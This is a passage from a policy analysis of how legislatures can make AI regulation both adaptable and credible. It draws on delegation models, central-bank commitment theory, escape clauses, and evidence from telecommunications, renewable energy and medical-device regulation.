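This proposal requires much more trust in the regulator than Schrepel's does. Public comments are one way an agency can learn that it has misunderstood the technology. Any administration could also use the exemption, so one that wanted to help a favoured company or catch up with a foreign rival could relax the criteria as quickly as a cautious one could tighten them. Courts could still strike down arbitrary decisions, but usually only after the new rule had begun to affect developers.

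Companies would lose the months of warning that a published draft gives them. But a licence would discourage developers from putting off safety work, because a developer that had not met the criteria could not release its model. The criteria could still change after the developer has paid for its tests. Mark and Scher recommend that regulators state clearly what a developer is entitled to and from what point. If the entitlement began before training, and the agency had to honour it under the criteria in force at the time, the developer could plan at least one model ahead.

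### More revisions, more lobbying

Every revision gives companies another chance to ask for a weaker rule. The last increase in the supercomputer threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, began with a letter from an industry group, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002. The President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make them. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making the servers, and some had no plans to. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign suppliers because, officials said, industry had already made its case informally.

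Supporters of adjustable rules reply that companies lobby over fixed laws too. California's legislators replaced the capability test in SB 1047 with a $100 million cost threshold after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the EU's decision to reopen the AI Act. A law that only a legislature can change may simply concentrate lobbying in a few large campaigns.

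Schrepel wants to make influence visible and harder to monopolise. Regulators would publish a log of every change, showing what triggered it, who contributed and why officials made it. Several bodies could start a review, so a company could not prevent one just by persuading the Commission to do nothing. He also wants officials to be able to both tighten and relax rules, because a power to do only one would favour one side.

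This reply is persuasive about secret influence, but less so about the influence of companies that simply turn up more often. A large developer can send experts to every technical review, while the public may not notice that a review is happening. As with Lohmann's example of the money supply, the audience for a change in a compute threshold is small and specialised. (Whether companies do in fact take over regulators with this much freedom is a separate question, on which there is a good deal of evidence.)

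Congress had already tried requiring officials to give reasons, but poor reasons did not stop the changes. Under the 1998 law, the President had to justify each increase in the supercomputer threshold by reporting on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000 and again in 2002, when its report came out five months after the increase had taken effect. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached a similar conclusion about the threshold under the new measure.

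## The case for discretion within set limits

Congress made the President explain each increase in the supercomputer threshold but let him choose how large it would be. It could have capped the increases, for example at a doubling each year. Supporters of limited discretion think choices like this determine whether a flexible rule can be credible. A legislature can decide in advance how far officials may change a rule, when, and on what evidence. Developers can then plan around those limits even if the rule changes.

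### A model of delegation

Economists study this problem with a model that Bengt Holmström developed in the late 1970s. A legislature has to set a rule, but the best rule depends on facts that only a regulator will see. The regulator's goals also differ slightly from the legislature's. The legislature can't pay her for good decisions, so it can only restrict her options.

Suppose the rule is a number that measures how strict AI testing requirements are, where 0 is the level that seems right today. The best level, t, depends on how the technology develops and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The regulator learns t, but she is more cautious than the legislature and prefers t + b. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the actual rule and t, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

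If the legislature fixes the rule at 0, it loses 1/3 on average. If it gives the regulator full discretion, she always chooses t + b and the legislature loses b². Full discretion is therefore better whenever b is below about 0.577, so even a regulator with quite different preferences can still do better than a rule that ignores what she knows.

The legislature can do better still by capping her choice at 1 − b. When t is below 1 − 2b, she chooses t + b as before. When t is higher, she can go only as high as the cap, which is within b of the best level. The average loss is b² − (2/3)b³, which is lower than the other two losses for any b between 0 and 1. If b is 0.3, the average loss is 0.333 under the fixed rule, 0.09 under full discretion and 0.072 under the cap.

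The cap is then 0.7, and the regulator reaches it whenever t is between 0.4 and 1. The average value of t in that range is also 0.7, so when she chooses the strictest rule the law allows, it is the rule the legislature would have chosen if it knew only that t was at least 0.4. A regulator who was too lenient by 0.3 would need a floor at −0.7 instead.

So far the legislature has cared only about how well the rule fits the facts, but developers also want to be able to predict the rule. A rough way to include this is to add k times the rule's variance to the loss, where k is the weight placed on predictability. The fixed rule has no variance. Full discretion has a variance of 1/3, so with b at 0.3, it becomes worse than the fixed rule once k exceeds 0.73. The cap removes the strictest rules, which reduces the variance to about 0.22, so discretion under the cap is better than the fixed rule until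 k reaches about 1.2. For larger k, the legislature can narrow the range further, for example to between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Average loss when b = 0.3 | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed at 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Full discretion | 0.090 | 0.423 | 0.757 |
| Cap at 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.289 | 0.506 |
| Range from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.189 | 0.220 | 0.251 |

However large k is, some range around 0 does better than the fixed rule, because the benefit of a very narrow range is proportional to its width, while the loss from variance is proportional to the width squared. In this model, unpredictability justifies tighter limits but never a complete ban on discretion. If developers can observe t themselves, the variance penalty overstates the loss, because they can predict a rule that moves with t.

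### Limiting one's own later choices

A government may want to limit itself as well as its regulators. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who wants to save but knows he will later be tempted to spend. He may also have a good reason to spend that nobody else can verify. He would spend too much if he kept full freedom to choose, but he couldn't respond to a real need if he gave it all up.

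In the model, his later self has a need θ for money now but acts as if it were θ/β, where a β below 1 represents temptation. Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and that β is 0.8. If his need is 1.3, he wants to spend as if it were about 1.6, which is above the highest possible need. Amador and colleagues prove that the best plan always limits how much he can spend now. With these numbers, he should be free to spend up to the amount he would choose at a need of 1.0. He would treat that need as 1.25, which is also the average of all needs between 1.0 and 1.5. The limit binds half the time. If temptation is weaker, with a β of 0.9, the limit binds only 27% of the time.

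Amador and colleagues apply the result to public spending, which citizens value but the administration in office values more. A legislature that expects to be tempted to relax AI testing is in a similar position. It might allow a three-month testing period to shrink to six weeks, but not to two, if a foreign rival pulls ahead. Nobody could prove how serious the rival's lead was, but the limit would apply whatever the government said about it.

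A simple cap or minimum is the best plan only if the needs follow a suitable distribution. Many standard distributions qualify, and nearly all do when the temptation is small. In other cases, it can also help to remove options in the middle. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example in which the best decision is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and the official always wants 0.1 more. If the law offers only those two options, she picks the right one every time, because the other is much further from what she wants. The best cap, at 0.9, would let her choose 0.5 when 0.4 was right. An AI law could similarly give a regulator a choice of only two fixed testing regimes.

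### What the delegation model leaves out

The legislature in the model knows how likely each value of t is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a legislature that doesn't, and that judges each rule by its worst case. The paper finds that no fixed set of limits then does better than both full discretion and no discretion. In the example above, the cap at 0.7 still loses 0.09 whenever t is below 0.4, exactly as full discretion does. Only drawing the limits at random improves on this, and the same is true in a version of Jia's model where the legislature knows only the average of t. Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, and a regulator whose powers depended on one would do little to reassure developers.

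For any t between −1 and 1, the cap still never loses more than full discretion does. It can lose more only if t falls outside the range that the legislature considered possible. If t turned out to be 2, the cap would lose 1.69, while full discretion would still lose only 0.09. For AI, this might happen if a new training method made even the strictest rule anyone had planned for too lenient.

The model also leaves out how developers respond. Their decision to build a testing facility doesn't depend on what they expect the regulator to do, so there is no hold-up problem, and the charge for variance is only a crude substitute for it. The regulator learns t perfectly, without effort or expense, although measuring the risks of a new AI model is difficult. And the legislature can't remove the cap after it sees what the regulator has chosen. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004)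 replaces this assumed commitment with repeated dealings.

### Officials with different priorities

In the delegation model, the legislature always wants a regulator who shares its preferences. This changes when people act on what they expect the regulator to do. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

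In the inflation example from the case for fixed rules, the bank weighted inflation at 0.5 relative to unemployment, and the economy ended up with 2% inflation and no lower unemployment. If the government instead appoints a banker who weights inflation at 2, inflation settles at 0.5%, because people know that she has less reason to surprise them with inflation. Unemployment is the same on average. But suppose a recession would raise unemployment by three points if the bank did nothing. A banker who shared society's priorities would use inflation to reduce the rise to one point, whereas the new banker would accept a rise of two points. A banker who cared only about inflation would not respond to the recession at all. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

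A government could use this approach for AI. If it feared that it would relax testing rules under pressure from rivals, it could appoint a regulator who cared more about safety than it did. If it feared instead that it would raise its demands once developers had built their facilities, it would need a different regulator, one who cared more about keeping its promises to developers. Either appointment would restrain the government only as long as it couldn't easily dismiss the regulator.

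In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1995) found a better arrangement for the simplest case, in which today's unemployment doesn't affect tomorrow's. The government sets the bank's inflation target below the rate it wants and lets the bank decide how to meet it. In the example, a bank with society's priorities overshoots its target by 2 points, so a target of −2% produces stable prices, and the bank still responds fully to recessions. The correction works because the government knows the size of the overshoot. An AI regulator's errors are harder to measure, since nobody publishes a monthly figure for adequate safety as they do for inflation.

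### Escape clauses that cost something to use

Lohmann proposed another improvement on Rogoff's design in 1992. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation, but it can override or dismiss her if it accepts some political damage. That damage would outweigh anything the government could gain in an ordinary year, but not in an extreme recession. The central banker knows this, so in an extreme recession she gives way just far enough to keep her job. The government therefore never has to use its power, and people still expect low inflation in normal times.

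The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the regulator from the earlier example, with a b of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, may exceed the cap if she accepts a penalty, such as a public inquiry into her decision. If the penalty is as bad for her as a loss of 0.1, she will exceed the cap whenever t is above about 0.72, which happens 14% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, she will exceed it only when t is above 1.1, so she keeps to the cap in every case the legislature planned for but can still exceed it in a real emergency. With a penalty of 4, she will keep to the cap until t reaches 2.4, which might be too late.

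The penalty for a breach depends on who is watching. Lohmann argues that the best audience can punish a breach but can also recognise a good excuse. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year. It regularly missed the target, but it explained why to the specialists who followed its policy, and its reputation didn't suffer. When German reunification made German monetary policy unsuitable for France, the French government had a sound reason to devalue the franc, but French voters would have been less understanding than those specialists were.

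An AI regulator's audience is closer to the Bundesbank's. The specialists who follow compute thresholds could tell a real breakthrough from an excuse, but they can't vote a government out by themselves. Lohmann's answer is to combine several audiences. The German states had little interest in the details of inflation, but they guarded their right to appoint members of the Bundesbank's council, which made interference politically damaging for the central government.

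Escape clauses are common outside AI. World trade rules let governments set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but require them to show special circumstances before exceeding it. Beshkar and Bond call this arrangement "cap and escape" (*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, 2017). Anthropic also put an escape clause in its safety policy.

### Writing limits into law

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, argue that Congress already behaves roughly as the delegation model recommends. It delegates most in areas where it makes policy badly itself, and it rarely delegates without constraints. In 1934, for example, Congress let the President cut tariffs by up to 50% without its further approval. The 50% limit is a cap in the model's sense.

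Their book Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), *Delegating Powers*, begins with a more elaborate case. By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to close surplus military bases, but each wanted to protect the one in his own district. Democrats also feared that the Defense Department would choose bases in their districts. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission and set strict limits:

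- The savings from each closure had to exceed its costs within six years.
- The defense secretary had fifteen days to accept or reject the whole list, with no amendments.
- Congress then had forty-five working days to reject the whole list. If it didn't, the closures went ahead.

The commission recommended closing 86 bases and reorganising another 54, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to stop it. Congress used almost the same procedure three more times by 1995, and the combined savings were an estimated $5.6 billion a year. The commitment to close bases was credible, but no town could predict whether its own base would be on the list. An AI law could fail developers in the same way if they trusted a regulator to stay within her powers but could not predict which of their models she would cover.

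Arnold and Bernardo (2025) offer a list of tools for AI laws in their response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. The Institute for Law & AI published the response, but the views are Arnold and Bernardo's own. They want officials to update thresholds but see three obstacles: companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the necessary expertise.

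To deal with overreach, they recommend purpose clauses, which state what future updates may and may not do. A clause might limit updates to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. This would stop an agency from using a law on catastrophic risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. But the agency would still have to decide which increases in risk were "substantial", and a developer might predict that decision wrongly.

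A numerical limit would be easier to predict than a purpose clause. A statute could let the agency lower its compute threshold by no more than a factor of ten each year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the agency could keep up. At a factor of sixty, the highest of the estimates mentioned earlier, it would fall further behind every year. A purpose clause would work better if compute needs fell unexpectedly fast, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

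Their remaining tools are procedural. The law would name the data and criteria that the agency must consider, schedule regular reviews with consistent timelines, and give companies notice and a chance to comment. It would also assign updates to a body with enough staff and access to experts. In the delegation model's terms, expertise helps the regulator see t, and published criteria help developers estimate it too. A company that knows the criteria can follow the same evidence and predict a change before the agency announces it.

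Arnold and Bernardo also want to let the agency make quick updates between reviews "when necessary". That is sensible if a dangerous new technique appears just after a review, but it means developers can never be sure a threshold will last until the next review. Lohmann's work suggests a compromise, in which the agency could act early but would take on some burden by doing so, such as having to defend the change before the legislature within a month.

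Set limits would make some changes harder than others. A law might exempt open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, unless the agency showed that these models materially increased a specific risk and that milder measures would not control it. Open-source developers would then know that the agency needed strong evidence before it could apply the law to them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group's final report, recommended ways to replace the measure itself as well as the number. This would have helped American exporters when MTOPS went out of date. Existing laws use only some of these tools. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53, unlike the EU's Act, requires only an annual reassessment of its definition. The FRONTIER Act would also give officials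 limited powers to change its rules.

Maldonado proposes that Congress ask a federal standards body to write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities and to update it regularly. Such a definition would track risk more closely than a compute threshold does. But unless Congress also limited how much each update could change, a developer would know less about its future obligations than it would under a fixed threshold.

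### Duties that start at a trigger

A legislature can also decide now what the law will require later, and leave officials only to determine whether the conditions have been met. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes three ways to do this for AI: triggers, which start a duty when something specific happens; sliding scales, which raise a requirement gradually; and decision trees, which apply different rules depending on how events turn out. A trigger could ban developers from training models on research about human psychological weaknesses once the models reached a set benchmark. A decision tree could restrict children's access to AI if it turned out to harm their education, as some researchers think social media has, or fund it if it helped.

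The idea has a long history in American law. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss *Field v. Clark*, a Supreme Court case about statutes in which Congress had decided to suspend certain provisions if particular events occurred. The President only had to determine whether those events had occurred. Many AI companies have voluntarily made similar conditional promises to adopt a specific safeguard if a model reaches a specific capability. Skladany considers these promises inadequate because they don't bind every company and carry no penalties.

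He argues that adaptive laws would give developers stability, because they would know in advance how the rules would change. He is right about the content of the rules, since a developer could design its security system for the requirements that would apply to its next model, which it couldn't do if an agency were going to write them later. But the developer wouldn't know when the trigger would operate, or whether it ever would. With a scheduled review, companies know the date but not what the new rule will be.

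Uncertainty about the trigger can still delay investment. If safety infrastructure is worthless unless the trigger operates, the developer from the earlier example will invest now only if it thinks the trigger has more than about a 93% chance of operating. A legislature could reduce the delay by adding an early trigger that requires developers to prepare, well before the main trigger requires them to comply.

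Skladany also reassures legislators that they could amend adaptive laws at any time. That makes the laws easier to pass, but it weakens his claim about stability, because a government that regretted a trigger could change it before it was reached.

### Enforcing the limits

Limited discretion still requires commitment. Somebody has to stop the regulator from exceeding the limits and the legislature from abandoning them, and both may face the pressure that made the limits necessary.

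A legislature can't easily correct an agency that departs from agreed policy. Epstein and O'Halloran describe "bureaucratic drift", in which an agency moves away from the policy that Congress and the President agreed on. Reversing the drift requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, so a change can survive if any one of them prefers it. This is a good reason to put the limits in the original statute, where a court can enforce them. Vague limits achieve little, however, because judges may be reluctant to overrule an agency on whether a model is among "the most advanced".

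Instead of monitoring every agency, Congress relies partly on complaints from the people affected, which political scientists call "fire alarms". AI developers would complain if a regulator exceeded her powers by making a rule too strict. They would have no reason to complain if she made it too lenient, and the public might not notice. The upper limit on strictness would therefore be better enforced than the lower one, unless safety groups or other outsiders could also challenge her decisions.

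Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study a government that can break its deficit limit and faces penalties only up to a certain size. Under suitable conditions, the best rule is a single limit with the maximum penalty for any breach, however small. If the penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, the best limit is one that the government will sometimes break. A breach therefore doesn't prove that the limit was badly designed. But only the government sees the shock, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a breach was caused by an extreme shock or by ordinary temptation.

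Triggers create similar arguments about facts. Skladany suggests that higher unemployment benefits could start automatically if AI led to job losses, but economists would disagree about how many jobs were lost to AI and how many to a recession. A capability trigger depends on tests, and a developer that runs its own tests can choose easy ones or stop before the model reaches the threshold. Independent testing would help, but a regulator that wanted to avoid a confrontation could still ask for more tests before declaring the trigger met.

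People can also manipulate a limit while legislators are still writing it. The requirement that base closures pay for themselves within six years came from Herbert Bateman, a congressman whose district included Fort Monroe in Virginia. It looked like a sensible safeguard against waste, but the fort still contained unexploded shells from the Civil War, and the savings from closing it would not have covered the cleanup for at least twenty-five years. The commission left the fort off its list of bases to close.

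## How firms respond when rules are unstable

If flexibility destroys credibility, we should expect companies to invest less wherever officials can change the rules, even if the officials have never done so. If nobody believes rigid rules, companies should be most reluctant to invest where they depend on fixed promises that a government will struggle to keep. If limited discretion works, companies should keep investing through repeated rule changes, as long as someone can stop arbitrary ones.

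Most of the evidence comes from telephone networks and power plants, where equipment is expensive, lasts for decades and is worth little anywhere else.

### Telephone companies after privatisation

Telephone companies are especially exposed to hold-up. They can't move their cables, and most of their customers are voters who would like lower prices.

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom regulated telecommunications companies. It found that many different procedures worked well enough as long as something restrained arbitrary decisions by officials. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not take place. But some countries might achieve that restraint only with inflexible rules, and in others public ownership might be the only feasible arrangement.

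Jamaica shows why a country might need inflexible rules. A Jamaican government with a parliamentary majority can rewrite any statute, so a statute gives investors little assurance. The government instead put the rules in a licence, which courts treat as a contract, and allowed appeals as far as the Privy Council in London. The licence guaranteed its holder a 25-year monopoly and an after-tax return of 17.5–20% on shareholders' money. Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, warned that such generous terms might tempt a later government to renegotiate. Jamaica began opening the market to competitors in 2000, well before the 25 years were up.

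Galal and Nauriyal (1995), in *Regulation of Telecom in Developing Countries*, made a similar quantitative comparison. They judged how well seven governments had protected companies from arbitrary changes, then looked at annual growth in the number of phone lines before and after reform.

| Country | Protection from arbitrary changes | Growth before reform | Growth after reform |
|---|---|---|---|
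| Chile | Strongest | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| Jamaica | Strongest | 6.2% | 18.8% |
| Argentina | In between | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Mexico | In between | 7.0% | 12.8% |
| Venezuela | In between | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Malaysia | Weakest | 17.6% | 12.3% |
| Philippines | Weakest | 7.2% | 4.9% |

The ranking fits the theory, but the theory does not easily explain the middle group. Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela regulated by decrees that a president could reverse, yet their networks grew about 80% faster than before. Privatisation may have raised investment regardless of how credible the promises were. The post-reform figures for these countries also cover only two or three years, when their governments badly wanted their wider economic reforms to succeed and so had good reason to keep their promises. Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations, and Galal and Nauriyal judged the protections after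 the fact.

The British case is the best evidence for limited discretion. When the government privatised British Telecom (BT) in 1984, the company's licence capped the average increase in many of its prices at three percentage points below inflation. The regulator later tightened this to 4.5 points, then 6.25, then 7.5. The move to 6.25 came in 1991, about two years before the cap was due for renewal. Investment in the sector jumped despite these changes.

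Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, argue that BT could have foreseen most of this. The regulator had announced in December 1985 that he would consider changing the licence if BT's rate of return kept rising, which it did. To change the licence, he needed BT's agreement or had to go through other agencies, and BT agreed to all the changes up to 1993. So the rules became much stricter, but in a predictable direction and through a procedure that BT could contest.

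Spiller and Vogelsang admit that the Conservatives' repeated election victories may explain part of the investors' confidence. BT was also very profitable and faced a new competitor, which gave it other reasons to modernise its network.

An independent regulator can also help reassure investors. *Regulation and Private Sector Investment in Infrastructure*, a statistical study of nine Latin American countries, found that setting up independent regulators was a major factor in how much private companies invested. Spiller cautions that independence alone is not enough, because an agency with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes.

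### Renewable energy and broken promises

Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether companies responded less to this requirement in states with a history of reversing energy policy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them.

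Companies did respond less in the states that had repealed. In an earlier presentation of the research, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), Fabrizio reported that companies in states without a repeal added an average of 28 megawatts of renewable capacity a year before the requirement and 204 afterwards. In states with a repeal, the average rose only from 45 to 108. Once Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, population, politics and other differences, the requirement had a statistically significant effect only in states without a repeal.

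Fabrizio found that a state's record affected investment that met the state's own requirement, but found no such effect on investment that met demand from the wider region. This may be because companies worry less about one government's reliability when they have customers elsewhere.

The comparison rests on few states, and those that repeal one energy law may differ from the rest in ways that also discourage investors. Fabrizio looked for differences in earlier investment trends and in the requirements themselves and found none. She got similar results when she predicted repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elected the utility commissioners. The study does not establish whether the repeals were mistakes. Some may have been the sensible corrections that supporters of adjustable rules want, but investors in a different part of the industry seem to have taken them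 as a warning.

By 2010, Texas had far surpassed its 2015 goal for renewable capacity, while Ontario had barely reached half of its 2010 target. Holburn (2012) argues that regulatory risk in Ontario was one cause. Other differences between the two places could also explain the gap.

Spain went further and changed the terms for plants that companies had already built. It had attracted investors to solar and wind power by offering fixed long-term returns. In 2010 it cut payments to existing solar plants, and in 2013 it reduced the guaranteed returns more broadly. This was a hold-up, but the promise Spain broke was a rigid one. The payments had contributed to large debts in its electricity system, so the case also supports the view that governments abandon fixed commitments when they become too expensive.

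Foreign investors sought compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investments. PV Tech's *First international lawsuit ruling in favour of Spain's feed-in tariff cuts* (2016) reported that Spain won the first award, over the 2010 solar cuts, in January 2016. Later tribunals disagreed with one another, according to the case list in *Spain*, from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD. One tribunal awarded the Japanese company Mitsui €31.5 million of the €199 million it claimed. Another found that Spain had breached the treaty but awarded the investors nothing, and a third dismissed a €99 million claim entirely.

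Investors who won awards against Spain have struggled to collect them. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the unpaid total above €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs. In October 2026, thirteen years after the main reform, courts in several countries were still hearing the disputes. Spain lost a case in Singapore over a €291 million award, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Two days later, the same newspaper reported in *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) that Spain had won in Belgium and recovered €75.7 million. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) counted 13 American rulings against Spain.

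Spain's case suggests that even under a treaty, a government may pay compensation for a broken promise only slowly and unevenly. Because such treaties protect foreign investors, an AI developer could not use one against its own government.

The awards measure what investors lost on existing plants. They don't show how many plants investors later decided not to build, or how much of any drop in construction was due to broken trust. Lower payments would have discouraged new solar farms even if Spain had announced the cuts decades in advance.

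### Policy uncertainty across the US economy

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index of policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mentioned the economy, policy and uncertainty together. They checked whether American companies that depended more on federal spending cut investment more when the index rose. Comparing companies in the same period helps remove the effect of a recession that hits all of them.

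The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a company that sold a quarter of its output to the federal government, Baker and colleagues estimate that a rise of this size reduced the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the typical 4.2% rate, and annual employment growth by 4.6 points. Sales did not fall significantly, as the theory of waiting predicts, since a company that puts off building a factory can still sell the output of its existing ones.

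This part of the study mostly concerns uncertainty about government purchases, but an AI developer is more likely to worry about regulation. Baker and colleagues also tested narrower indexes. Their results imply that doubling uncertainty about financial regulation lowered financial companies' investment rate by only about 0.14 points, while doubling uncertainty about health care policy lowered health care companies' rate by about 0.8 points. The effect of unstable regulation therefore seems to vary a lot between industries, and nobody has estimated it for AI.

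Across the economy as a whole, a large rise in the index was followed by a drop in investment of about 6%. Baker and colleagues caution that bad economic news may cause both the uncertainty and the drop. When they controlled for consumer confidence, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by between a third and a half.

### Going first through an unclear procedure

Companies may also hesitate because they don't know what the regulator will accept. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied this in American medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the process than the companies that followed it. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

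Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approving the first device. Approval became much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. Part of the delay therefore comes from working out what an application should contain, and competitors can then benefit from what the first company learned. Small companies were less likely to go first, probably because they found the extra cost harder to bear.

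Stern could compare only devices that companies had submitted, so the study omits any that nobody developed because going first looked too expensive. Evidence on Europe's device rules has been weaker. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, until recently the claim that delays under those rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' self-reports.

AI developers could face the same problem. If a new law required them to prove that a model was safe, the first applicant would spend months working out with the regulator what counted as proof. Its rivals could copy the result, so each developer would have a reason to wait for another to apply first. Stern's findings suggest that the regulator could reduce this problem by publishing guidelines, without promising never to change them or the rule.

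### Which AI safety work needs a stable rule

None of these studies covers AI developers, and there is little evidence on how those companies respond to unstable rules. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so it would be hard to repeat Fabrizio's comparison for AI.

The older evidence probably applies best to safety work that takes years. To protect a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service, a developer may have to redesign its data centres, replace hardware and vet its staff. A facility for testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon needs secure laboratories and rare specialists. Outside auditors have to train people and agree on methods before they can inspect anyone. But a developer needs only weeks to change the filters on a model's answers, tighten the checks on who may use it,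 or add a chapter to a safety report.

Suppose a rule will take effect in two years, but an election three months before that date will decide whether it survives. A developer can wait for the result before changing its filters and still be on time. But if a secure data centre takes eighteen months to build, the developer must start fifteen months before the election to meet the deadline, and doubt about the rule may stop it from investing. Unstable rules may therefore push developers towards safety measures they can adopt quickly, even if those are less useful.

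A firm's response also depends on what the work would be worth without the rule. A developer has its own reasons to protect a model that was expensive to train, though it may spend less than the public would like, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Audit firms are more exposed to a repeal, since many of their customers would hire them only because a law required it. Testing facilities are probably in between. If California, New York and the EU required similar tests, a developer could keep using its facility after one of them repealed its law, much as the power companies Fabrizio studied could rely on demand from the wider region.

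AI developers replace their chips every few years, whereas telephone cables last for decades. A five-year promise of stable rules might therefore cover most of the useful life of a developer's equipment, though it would give BT little comfort.

### When doubt makes companies more careful

Uncertainty could also have the opposite effect, if companies that don't know how strict a future rule will be prepare for the strictest version.

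For example, suppose that strong security adds 30 to the cost of a data centre if the developer includes it from the start, but costs 120 to install later. If the probability that the government will require it is q, waiting costs 120q on average, so the developer should include it now whenever q is above 25%. In the earlier example of the value of waiting, the developer needed to be about 93% sure that the rule would survive. The threshold is lower here because delay makes the work four times as expensive. So although firms may hold back investment when they doubt that a rule will last, uncertainty about how much stricter it will become can encourage them to invest.

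This works only if the developer can guess what a stricter rule would look like. BT could expect a tighter version of the same price cap. If a new AI rule might require a completely different security design, the developer could spend the 30 and still have to pay for the replacement. A developer that expected stricter rules might also hurry to release a model before they took effect, especially if the law exempted models already on the market.

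In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, people who worked with drug and device companies described a "caution first" culture and complained that unclear rules made companies too careful. But this caution mostly meant delaying projects that the interviewees considered beneficial. An AI company that behaved the same way might release fewer models, which would reduce some risks, without building any testing facilities.

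In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A year later it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, again citing legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced the same uncertainty and signed the code. Meta was campaigning for lighter rules at the time, and neither of its decisions shows whether it spent more or less on safety.

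## How far agencies can change AI rules, and how fast

BT kept investing under a tightening price cap, partly because the regulator could not change the cap alone. American agencies face a different check, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. To change a rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments, give reasons and defend them in court if anyone sues. These steps should warn companies of changes and stop arbitrary ones. In AI policy, though, the government has often acted by executive order, export control or private letter, which avoid most of these steps.

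### How a US agency changes a rule

An agency can make binding rules only if Congress has given it the power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI models, and they think no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier models in general. A federal licensing system would therefore need a new statute.

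An agency that has the power then goes through these steps:

1. It drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks costs and benefits, reviews the draft for up to 90 days.
2. It publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days but sometimes for 180 if the rule is complex.
3. It answers the comments and writes the final rule, which OIRA can review for another 90 days.
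4. It publishes the final rule and normally waits 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.
5. Companies or other people whom the rule harms can sue, and a court may suspend the rule while it decides.

With a 60-day comment period, these stages can take 300 days, not counting the time the agency spends on research, drafting and answering comments. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) cite several agencies' estimates of how long rulemaking takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation puts its average at 1.5 years. A small change to a definition might take less time.

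If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low estimate mentioned earlier, it would fall about fivefold in the time it took an agency working at the Department of Transportation's pace to change a threshold. At the Food and Drug Administration's pace, it would fall nearly fiftyfold.

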